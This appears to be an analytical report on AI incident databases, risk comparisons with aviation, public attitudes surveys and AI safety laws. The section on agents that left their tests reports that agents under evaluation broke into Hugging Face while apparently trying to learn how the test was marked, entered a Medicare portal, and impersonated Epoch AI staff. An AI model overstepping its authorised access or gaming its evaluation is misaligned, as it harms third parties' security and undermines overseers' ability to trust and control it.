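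The scale of use matters more here than the number of lawsuits. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. If ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk of death for even a tiny fraction of them, the effect could exceed all the deaths in the incident databases, and neither journalists nor courts would be able to detect it.

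Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used AIID to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Because some of the 2025 entries summarised harm to large numbers of people, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. This increase does not show that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous in a year.

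### AI agents that left their tests

The incidents that alarmed people most in 2026 involved computer break-ins. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seem to have been trying to learn how the test would be marked. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI never ran the check they were investigating, and monitoring software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach if anyone had switched it on for the test.

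AI agents being tested also entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Medicare pays for treatment but doesn't deliver it, so a breach threatens personal data and payments more directly than it threatens patients. Then in late October, agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff, according to the AI Incident Database.

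These cases harmed computer security, and the accounts of them describe no physical injuries. They still belong in a record of AI accidents. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack a practice target, but they broke into Hugging Face, which nobody wanted. That was an unauthorised action of the kind that worried Australian experts in 2025. It was also a near miss in the safety engineering sense, because the same behaviour on a hospital's network could have interrupted someone's care. Two or three break-ins at organisations that don't run anything critical aren't enough to estimate how likely that is.

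### Errors in both directions

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how likely each use is to cause harm. Only the last measures danger, but an increase in any of the three can raise the count.

Some of the growth in recorded incidents comes from how compilers search for them. At least 15 of the 148 entries that AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million inhabitants. Atherton says reports of fake election videos led him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The choice of database can matter even more. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents that harmed or endangered children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor and 47 from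 AIID.

Automatic collection also produces false alarms. The OECD's monitor listed one fake video of an Indian actress twice within two days. It classified a 12-hour outage of Microsoft's office software as an AI incident because an AI assistant was among the services that went down, although Microsoft denied that AI had caused the outage.

Other biases make the record too small. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws specifically requiring reports of AI incidents as of May 2026. Those laws cover few systems and don't guarantee that the public will see the reports. News stories favour sudden, dramatic events, especially those reported in English. If the hypothetical triage software slightly delayed treatment in 500 hospitals and one extra patient died in each, the deaths might never make the news. Companies rarely supply the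 missing information. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 AIID incidents and found only 48 tagged with a response in which the developer, the user or somebody else in society acknowledged what had happened.

The databases probably contain too many events that angered or frightened people but in which AI played only a minor part, and too few ordinary deaths that AI made slightly more likely without attracting attention. Because these errors affect different kinds of harm, they don't cancel out.

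### Forecasts to 2030

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) quotes the Stanford AI Index's counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, which is growth of about 55% a year. A statistical model fitted to the AI Incident Database's history projects that the yearly number will be six to eleven times higher by 2030, which would require growth of 43% to 62% a year. If growth continued at about 55%, near the middle of that range, there would be about 3,200 incidents in 2030.

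The forecast is plausible as a prediction of how many entries the database will contain. It assumes that growth won't level off, that no new law will change behaviour, and that editors will find and add cases at an ever faster rate. In tests on 2022 to 2024, the method didn't always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. It predicts the largest increases in misuse, misinformation and system failures. The first two would add many fake videos but few accidental deaths.

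The count of incidents would rise in the same way if each use of AI became safer but people used it much more, so the curve is not a forecast of danger. *The Watchtower Imperative* takes the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it. That may well be true, but the count alone doesn't establish it. The OECD's monitor shows that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all news about AI, which is a small reason for caution about the curve.

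### Has any AI accident killed 50 people?

One entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) seems to pass the threshold easily. On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of a bombing campaign, American forces hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and put the total between 157 and 168. Iranian officials have said at least 175. The forces involved used the Maven Smart System, targeting software that reportedly includes Anthropic's Claude. In the AIID entry, *Incident 1492*, an automatic classifier lists AI as the main cause and labels the harm unintentional.

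The evidence for that label is weak. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary American investigation found that officers had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once been part of the military base next door. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the base would have been on a target list people had compiled over decades, and that an internet search could have revealed the school. Its sources were former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Some of them may prefer that explanation, but it fits the preliminary finding. It also means AI might have prevented the strike if somebody had used it to compare old and new satellite pictures.

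So an AI system probably did not pick out the school, but it may have played a less direct role. Maven lets staff plan in minutes what used to take hours, and people who must approve many more targets have less time to notice that one has a new wall and a separate entrance. Investigators were examining whether AI or other software contributed, but five months after the strike the Pentagon had not published its findings. If they show that over-reliance on Maven led officers to skip a check, the strike would count as an AI accident and meet the threshold of 50 deaths.

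The other candidate is Google's earthquake warning system for Android phones. In February 2023 it underestimated the first of the earthquakes that killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, and it failed to send urgent alerts to millions of people. Some of them might have reached safety with a few seconds' notice. As with the Patriot battery at Dhahran, a safeguard failed, and nobody can say how many people a working one would have saved. It is also debatable whether an algorithm that estimates an earthquake's size from phones' motion sensors should count as AI.

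No single accident has been shown to have killed 50 people because of an AI system, but how confident we can be that none has depends on the kind of accident. Confidence can be high for accidents such as air crashes or chemical plant explosions, because the bodies would be in one place, officials would investigate, and reporters would be eager to blame AI. It should be much lower for military operations, because armies control the evidence. The records could miss far more than 50 deaths if they were scattered across many hospitals or private conversations.

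## How safe do people say AI must be?

In the 2025 edition of SARA, the Australian survey of AI risks, 94% of 933 respondents expected AI systems to match or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland's School of Psychology, who led the survey, claims in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) that AI falls short of this standard by a factor of at least 4,000.

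Respondents remained cautious when the safer choice meant delaying AI or giving up benefits. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for ending climate change and gaining 20 extra years of life.

Only 23% trusted technology companies to make sure that AI is safe. When asked what stops people from using AI, 57% of SARA respondents mentioned privacy and 32% mentioned distrust of the companies that make it. Given a choice of two priorities for the government, 72% chose managing risks over driving innovation. More respondents worried that the government would regulate AI too little (74%) than too much (26%), and 83% thought that regulation already lagged behind the technology.

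About nine in ten said that certain safeguards would increase their trust: compulsory safety tests for the most advanced systems, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A national AI safety institute would do the same for 90%, according to *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), a press release from the campaign group Australians for AI Safety. The government announced such an institute on 25 November 2025. SARA's technical report, cited in the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), is dated the next day. But Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) found that only 9% of Australians had heard of the institute, so it can't have reassured most of them. It is also easy to tell a pollster that a safeguard would increase your trust.

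### Where the figure of 4,000 comes from

Noetel's article gives the ratio without showing the calculation, but the odds from the 2022 forecasting tournament produce almost exactly the same figure. Hadshar lists the median forecasts for two outcomes by 2100: an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and human extinction caused by AI. The calculation converts each forecast into expected deaths in a population of eight billion, spreads the total over 75 years, and compares the result with the roughly 150 people who die on commercial flights each year.

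| Step | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Expected deaths, if it kills 800 million | 17.0 million | 96 million |
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths, if it kills 8 billion | 30.4 million | 240 million |
| Total expected deaths | 47.4 million | 336 million |
| Expected deaths per year, over 75 years | 632,500 | 4.48 million |
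| Divided by 150 aviation deaths per year | About 4,200 | About 29,900 |

These results match both of Noetel's figures, "at least 4,000" for expert forecasters and 30,000 for AI experts. They also match his comparison to five Dreamliners crashing every day, because 632,500 deaths a year is about 1,730 a day, or nearly 350 people on each of five planes.

Extinction accounts for 64% of the expected deaths in the superforecasters' forecasts and 71% in the experts'. The superforecasters gave extinction a probability of only 0.38%, but without it their ratio falls to about 1,500.

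The experts' ratio is seven times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters spent four months in discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Only the superforecasters' 2% comes from people with proven records in forecasting tournaments, although Noetel describes the whole range of 2% to 12% that way. The 12% is the median of 30 AI experts, whom the organisers recruited for their knowledge of the subject.

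Other reasonable choices give quite different ratios:

| Change to the superforecasters' calculation | AI's expected deaths compared with aviation's |
|---|---|
| None | 4,200 times |
| Count extinction only once, since it is also a catastrophe | 3,900 times |
| Use only the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts | 1,900 times |
| Use the aviation death rate for 2018–2022, one in 13.7 million boardings | 1,900 times |
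| Compare the yearly risk to someone who takes four flights a year | 600 times |
| Use the forecasts for 2030 and spread the deaths over eight years | 70 times |

The last row matters most for Noetel's wording because his article says "current AI development" is 4,000 times riskier than aviation. The superforecasters expected nearly all the danger to come after 2030, from systems that did not yet exist. Averaging over 75 years counts much of that later risk as present risk.

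More recent forecasts don't settle whether the figure is right. In 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave odds of 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. Applied to those odds, the same method gives ratios of about 1,400 and 7,100, before adding anything for extinction.

Some of the assumptions also make the ratio too low. A catastrophe short of extinction could kill far more than a tenth of humanity. And the tournament figures are medians, so a few very high forecasts hardly affect them.

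### A forecast compared with a death count

A more serious objection is that the calculation compares a forecast for AI with a death count for aviation. The 150 aviation deaths happened, but the 632,500 AI deaths are an average over possible futures, in most of which AI doesn't kill people on this scale. The ratio doesn't mean that AI now kills 4,000 times as many people as planes do.

A fair comparison would also count the rare disasters that flying might help cause, such as pandemics, because airliners spread infections between continents within a day. The same superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that a natural or engineered disease would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. If air travel were responsible for 1% of those deaths, a share invented here for illustration, it would add about 1,900 expected deaths a year to aviation's 150. The superforecasters' ratio would fall from 4,200 to about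 300.

But comparing only recorded deaths would be misleading too. Nobody has shown that any single AI accident has killed 50 people, so AI would look safer than flying. A disaster that could happen only once wouldn't appear in the record beforehand, however likely it was. Nuclear regulators face the same difficulty and also rely on calculated risks, but engineers can base those partly on how often pumps and valves fail, while the AI forecasts rest mostly on judgement.

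The forecasts also cover misuse, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, so the ratio of 4,000 can't describe the risk of accidents alone. It works best as an illustration that even a 2% chance of an enormous disaster is a large risk, which would still be true if the ratio were 300.

### Risks people choose and risks they don't

In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much danger a society accepts from people's behaviour instead of their opinions. He assumed that societies find an acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so he could infer what people accept from death statistics for established technologies. He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in money.

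Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones that bring a similar benefit, such as living near a power station. He also found that acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit. By that rule, people would accept eight times the risk from a technology twice as useful.

Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks suggests that the aviation standard might be too lenient for an AI catastrophe, because people can choose not to fly but can't opt out of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is closer to the skier, and might reasonably accept a much less reliable product. SARA's 94% covers "AI systems" in general, so it combines risks that Starr would have judged by very different standards.

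Starr's method has an obvious weakness, because people often put up with dangers they don't find acceptable. A miner in 1900 may have gone underground because the alternative was hunger. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on how he had handled it. In the 1978 study of 30 hazards, psychologists instead asked people how safe each activity ought to be. Respondents thought most of the activities should be safer than they were. They agreed with Starr that voluntary activities could be riskier, but they also allowed more risk when a hazard was familiar or controllable, so their tolerance of voluntary risks may partly reflect dread of the involuntary ones rather than a preference for choice.

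Asking people directly also has a problem, because almost everyone would like almost everything to be safer. If people think ordinary activities are already too dangerous, it isn't surprising that 94% want a new one to be as safe as the safest form of transport.

### How much safer than a human driver?

Researchers have studied these demands most closely for self-driving cars, which can be compared with human-driven ones. In "How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?" (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk. Some respondents judged human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. The researchers then compared the levels of risk that equal shares of the two groups accepted.

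Respondents would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the respondents would find the cars broadly acceptable, meaning that they would have little further concern, only if the risk were about 100 times lower than the current risk on the roads. These two standards differ by a factor of at least 20, so a pollster who asks only how safe a technology "should" be could get either answer.

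In three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan traced the high demands partly to overconfidence. Most drivers think they are better than average. Suppose a self-driving car crashes 20% less often than the average driver. A woman who believes she crashes half as often as average will think the car is 60% more dangerous than she is, and will refuse to let it drive. She may be right, but most people who reason this way must be overestimating how safely they drive.

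Waymo's driverless taxis offer a rough test of these stated standards. The company reported an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes, which makes the taxis nearly seven times as safe as human drivers on that measure. They meet the tolerable level in Liu's survey but fall far short of the 100-fold level. Yet Waymo reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025. A company can therefore find plenty of customers without meeting the standard that half of people say they want, though the figure doesn't show what everyone would accept, because nervous people stayed out of the cars.

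Waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars could also lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared many possible futures in "The Enemy of Good" (2017). In most of them, putting the cars on sale when they were slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting, and the difference over several decades could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. This argument applies much better to cars, which engineers can recall and repair after a crash, than to loss of control of AI.

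### Britain's limits on tolerable risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has published figures for how much risk of death a society should accept. It developed them for nuclear power stations in the 1980s and set them out for industry generally in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The HSE treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as intolerable for workers. For members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, the limit is one in 10,000. It considers a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable.

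In between, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. The operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. So even when a factory stays under the limit, its managers must explain why they rejected each remaining improvement.

On the superforecasters' odds, AI would fall just within the public's limit. Their 632,500 expected deaths a year amount to a risk of about one in 12,600 for each of the world's eight billion people. The AI experts' odds give one in 1,800, more than five times the limit. A risk 4,000 times higher than aviation's could still be tolerable, since aviation is exceptionally safe and the average person flies only about once every two years.

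The same odds, however, fail the HSE's separate test for accidents that kill many people at once. The HSE considers an industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is higher than one in 5,000 a year. A 2.13% chance over 75 years is about one in 3,500 a year. The superforecasters therefore gave the deaths of 800 million people a higher annual probability than the HSE would allow for the deaths of 50.

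This comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because the HSE's test applies to a single site, not to a technology used worldwide. Aviation as a whole would also fail it, since an airliner crash kills more than 50 people somewhere in most years. The forecasting panel's odds of an AI harm event by 2050 work out to only about 4% a year. AI is expected to be safer than flying for accidents of that size, and it looks more dangerous in the forecasts only because they include disasters that no airline could cause.

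AI has no agreed limits of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) refers to the HSE and to aviation and nuclear regulators, all of which have long experience with such limits. Schuett, Choi and colleagues wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate for AI. Someone would also have to show that a system met any limit, which may be harder than choosing the limit.

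The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been preparing a survey on how much control people would give AI in five situations, including driving an airliner between the runway and the terminal, according to Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* A system will still have to pass every technical test even if the public approves of its use, and the agency says it won't introduce a technically safe system without considering whether people trust it.

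### When safety has a price

SARA's questions about delay and lost benefits are more informative than its aviation question because people had to weigh the risk against a benefit. Half refused a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for 20 more years of life, even though the trade would be excellent for someone who cared only about living longer. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, a 1% chance of one would give each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Someone with 40 years left would lose about two weeks of life on average.

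People could have good reasons to refuse. They may doubt that AI would deliver the benefits, or think it wrong to risk other people's lives. Some probably pictured extinction, which would shorten the same person's life by about five months on average but would also end everything people hope to leave behind. Their answers show that they don't judge risk by expected deaths, which the figure of 4,000 measures.

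The ten-year delay is a closer decision than the 80% support suggests. If a catastrophe killed 800 million people, cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% would prevent 36 million expected deaths. But about 62 million people die each year from all causes. If advanced AI could prevent 6% of those deaths, for instance by finding new medicines, a ten-year delay would lead to about as many deaths as it prevented. A respondent who heard only that AI would arrive later might not think of the deaths it could have prevented in the meantime.

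Support for slowing down looks much lower when a pollster doesn't promise a large gain in safety. In a newer poll by Resolve Political Monitor, 31% of Australians wanted AI to develop more slowly and 10% wanted a pause, according to *Người dân Australia gia tăng lo ngại về AI* by the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV. The two results are compatible, because many people would accept a delay that made AI ten times safer but doubt that a general slowdown would do so.

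People's answers also change when they are offered a middle option. Minderoo found that 69% of Australians preferred strict rules when the only alternative was minimal ones, close to the 72% in SARA who put risks before innovation. But when people could choose a balanced approach that protected them and allowed innovation, it was the most popular answer. SARA's two-option questions therefore show which side people favor, but probably exaggerate how strongly they favor it.

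Australians may also support a long delay because they expect few benefits from AI and so feel they would give up little by waiting. The Lowy Institute's *artificial intelligence majority say risks outweigh benefits* reports that 64% think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up 12 percentage points since 2024. Support for a delay might shrink if AI produced a cure for a common cancer, as Starr's rule about benefits would predict.

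People can sincerely demand strict safety standards for AI and still use it. Melbourne Business School found that only 41% of Australians think AI systems are safe and secure to use. In a privacy regulator's survey described in Information Age's *Australians may love genAI, but we don’t trust it*, just 4% said AI companies deserve their trust, yet about 10.5 million Australians use ChatGPT. A student who stops using a chatbot loses its help but does almost nothing to prevent a global catastrophe, so she can sensibly keep using it and still vote for stricter rules. She may also take a small risk for her own convenience but object when a company imposes a larger one on everybody.

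A 2005 review of 28 studies by James Murphy and colleagues found that people typically said they would pay about 35% more than they actually paid, with much larger gaps in a few studies. Most of the studies involved modest sums. Nobody has measured what the public would actually pay for a ten-year delay in AI, so applying a 35% correction to the amounts people state would be a guess.

Japan's experience with nuclear power is a better guide to how people respond when safety costs them money. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors and kept most of them closed for years. People continued to demand safety even though electricity became more expensive and the country had to import more fuel. But energy prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in February 2023 an *Asahi Shimbun* poll found that 51% of Japanese voters supported restarting reactors, the first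 majority since the disaster.

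## What do people ask governments and companies to do, and does it become law?

Nearly nine in ten Americans want independent reviewers to check the most powerful AI systems before release, but no American law now in force requires this. Existing laws mostly make companies publish safety plans they write themselves and report the most serious incidents. Where there is evidence of how these laws came about, expert advice and company lobbying seem to have influenced them much more than public opinion did.

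### Support for specific safeguards

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is a detailed survey of what American voters want done about AI. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which also commissioned the 2023 poll on accidental catastrophe, questioned 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents came from online panels that people volunteer to join, and the stated margin of error is 4.2 percentage points. YouGov did the fieldwork in 2023, but the institute wrote and ran this survey itself.

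The full wording in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the most striking results came from questions that didn't include the strongest objection to the policy, although the report says most questions did. The 86% who want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems agreed with a one-sentence statement. Voters preferred compulsory guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but the question described what guardrails would prevent without mentioning their possible drawbacks.

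Eight other questions did give arguments on both sides, and support for the policies they asked about ranged from 55% to 71%. The table leaves out one of these questions, on export controls.

| Policy | Objection that voters heard | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Cybersecurity rules for AI developers | Costly compliance, slower development | 70% | 14% | 17% |
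| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Legal disputes, leaks of company secrets | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Formal safety review before release | Red tape, officials deciding which products reach the public | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| A permanent legal basis for the federal AI testing office | Bureaucracy, government influence over the industry | 64% | 17% | 20% |
| Government tests for national security risks | Government influence, slower American development | 59% | 23% | 18% |
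| Shared safety standards with other countries | Foreign influence, China carrying on without limits | 55% | 26% | 19% |

These figures look much weaker than those from polls that leave out the objections. A week later, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults and found that 89% supported independent review before release, 89% wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. But Verasight counted nobody as unsure about independent review, since supporters and opponents add up to 100%. Excluding unsure voters from AIPI's results too raises support for compulsory tests from 71% to 85%. The two polls asked about slightly different policies, but the objection seems to have made people hesitate more than it turned them against testing.

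Support also depends on which objection people hear. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% disagreed. People seem willing to wait for AI, but they are less sure about giving officials or foreign governments more influence, the objections raised to the two least popular policies in the table. When Fox News (2026) asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence.

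Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. Voters polled by AIPI preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the same ban by 66% to 21%.

People are less sure who should be in charge. In Verasight's poll, 49% of respondents would give the government the final say in a safety dispute with a company, 16% would give it to the company, and 35% weren't sure. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% wanted the federal government to lead on regulation, 15% preferred the states, and a third had no answer.

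Public opinion on liability is even harder to judge from these surveys. Eom and colleagues found that 65% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. Software can't pay damages, so a legislator can't tell from this result whether people think the developer or the user should pay.

People also want humans to stay involved. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 81% of respondents said they would want both AI and a human to read their medical scans, even if AI had been proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% wanted AI alone. Because people tend to defer to automated systems (automation bias), a human check could reassure patients without making them much safer.

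AIPI's report has some flaws. According to one heading, every oversight measure it tested had more than 65% support among Republicans, but its tables show 62% for required government review, 61% for government-led standards and 49% for shared international standards. Its age pattern is also odd. It found that 73% of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35, while an AP-NORC poll in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. AIPI's panels may have attracted young people who are unusually keen on technology. But pollsters without AIPI's agenda find majorities at least as large, so the main result doesn't depend on its report.

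### Why politicians can ignore a large majority

A poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Only about 2% both expected extinction and gave AI priority. That is about one in 14 of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the roughly one in 18 among everyone else.

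Voters may have sensible reasons for this. The published result mentions no deadline, so some may have been thinking of the distant future. Others may doubt that any politician can do much about it. The AP-NORC poll also found that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, so voters who do care have no obvious party to choose.

In Australia, demand for strict AI rules has grown without AI becoming a higher priority. A survey of 2,010 adults in Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that support for strict rules rose from 28% in August 2025 to 36% in January 2026. The share who considered AI an important issue barely changed, from 69% to 68%, and AI ranked eighth out of ten technology issues, below privacy, jobs and misinformation. AI affects all three, so the ranking probably understates how much people care about what AI does.

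In the November 2026 US midterm elections, voters named the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy, according to CBS News (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were still a major factor for more than half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one in their community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns.

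A politician who blocks a data centre can please voters without making any AI system safer. Still, some of the opposition to data centres may reflect a wish for AI rules. In an AIPI poll, voters preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI regulation, by 57% to 21%. Support for a ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres with safety rules and help for workers.

### Should campaigners talk about jobs instead of catastrophe?

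*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the November 2025 paper that found extinction to be the weakest theme for moving people to act, proposes that campaigners start with everyday concerns such as jobs and children. They would then press for measures that also guard against catastrophe, such as audits, tests before release and clear liability. The paper argues that politicians won't stand up to a powerful industry unless voters care a lot, and that voters care about things they can connect to their own lives. It compares this approach to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became a single environmental policy.

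In the message test, each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of 18 short messages, and respondents picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. This method stops people from rating every message highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children.

However, the test only ranks the messages against one another. It doesn't show that the winning messages would make anyone act, or that warnings of extinction would put people off. Participants in the paper's focus groups rarely connected their jobs with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The paper also offers psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails, such as people's reluctance to think about death, but says nobody has tested these directly for AI.

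Laws prompted by everyday harms may also do little about larger accidents. After several families blamed chatbots for teenagers' suicides, California passed SB 243 in October 2025. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to software. These rules are sensible, and the deaths clearly helped to produce them, but the law doesn't require companies to test whether an AI agent will stay within its instructions. The paper acknowledges that campaigns could stall at this stage.

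Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about catastrophe and warning about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe didn't make people consistently less worried about immediate harms. And California had already passed SB 53, a law specifically about catastrophic risk, two months before the paper appeared, even though few voters considered AI a priority. The paper's supporters could reply that the law is weak because so few voters were watching. That seems partly right, given the bill's history.

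### Do accidents turn concern into demand?

The best before-and-after evidence comes from self-driving cars. In late 2017, 63% of American drivers told the motoring organisation AAA they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In April 2018, a month after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, the figure was 73%. It was still 71% the following January.

The ten-point rise is too large to be chance in surveys of about 1,000 people, but the Tempe crash may not explain all of it. A Tesla driver died in California five days later while using Autopilot, and both crashes were in the news. The figure had been 78% in early 2017, before either crash, so it had recently changed by more than ten points without a famous accident.

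Being afraid to ride in a self-driving car is also different from demanding a law. After Herzberg's death in 2018, Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and a Senate bill that would have helped companies put more self-driving cars on the road failed the same year. But the federal regulator did not require companies to report crashes until 2021.

The agent break-ins of 2026 had even less visible effect on general opinion. The large change came earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period, so economic worries may have done more than any accident to turn people against AI.

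The Annenberg survey is useful because 93% of its respondents took part in both waves, the first in February and March and the second in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. Opposition to nearby data centres rose from 49% to 61%, which is too large a change to be chance. Most of the second wave came before news of the break-ins, so it is mainly a baseline. But it shows that opinion can move quickly when people see a direct effect on their own neighbourhood.

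After the break-ins, 55% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times. The report gives no earlier figure for comparison. In March, three weeks after the strike on the school in Minab, 51% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll opposed using AI to select military targets. There is no earlier figure for that question either.

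More than 80% of people already want safety rules, so an accident may not increase support much, but it could do more to make the issue a priority. Jain compares AI to abortion in the United States, where polls did little to predict how strongly voters would react after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right. A break-in that injures nobody is a weak test of whether an AI accident could cause a similar reaction.

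Accidents can also change the law without changing public opinion much. Congress passed laws after the 2003 blackout and the 737 MAX crashes. In both cases, investigators had identified a specific weakness, and a regulator already existed to fix it. The United States has no such regulator for general-purpose AI.

### What the law now requires

| Measure | Main duties | Public demands it meets | Best-documented influences |
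|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | Disclosure, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Expert advice, company lobbying |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster reporting and a state oversight office | Disclosure, incident reporting, a dedicated regulator | California's law, company lobbying |
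| Illinois law, audits from 2028 | Independent audits | Independent checks | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose AI, enforceable since August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Testing, incident reporting, a regulator that can impose fines | Expert advice, public consultation, company lobbying |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, all voluntary | Independent checks, but only as a promise | Unclear; it followed the summer's incidents |

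California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

California can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but it doesn't decide what a good framework contains. Voters polled by AIPI preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, but California's law is closer to the company-led approach. Its reporting duty is also narrow. It might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody was hurt, unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

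An earlier bill, SB 1047, came much closer to what the public says it wants, requiring annual independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Several large AI companies lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated the largest models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and when he signed SB 53 a year later, his office presented the law as a response to their recommendations. Legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits before the final vote, and Anthropic had endorsed the bill. These events clearly show the influence of experts and companies, but not that legislators were following the polls.

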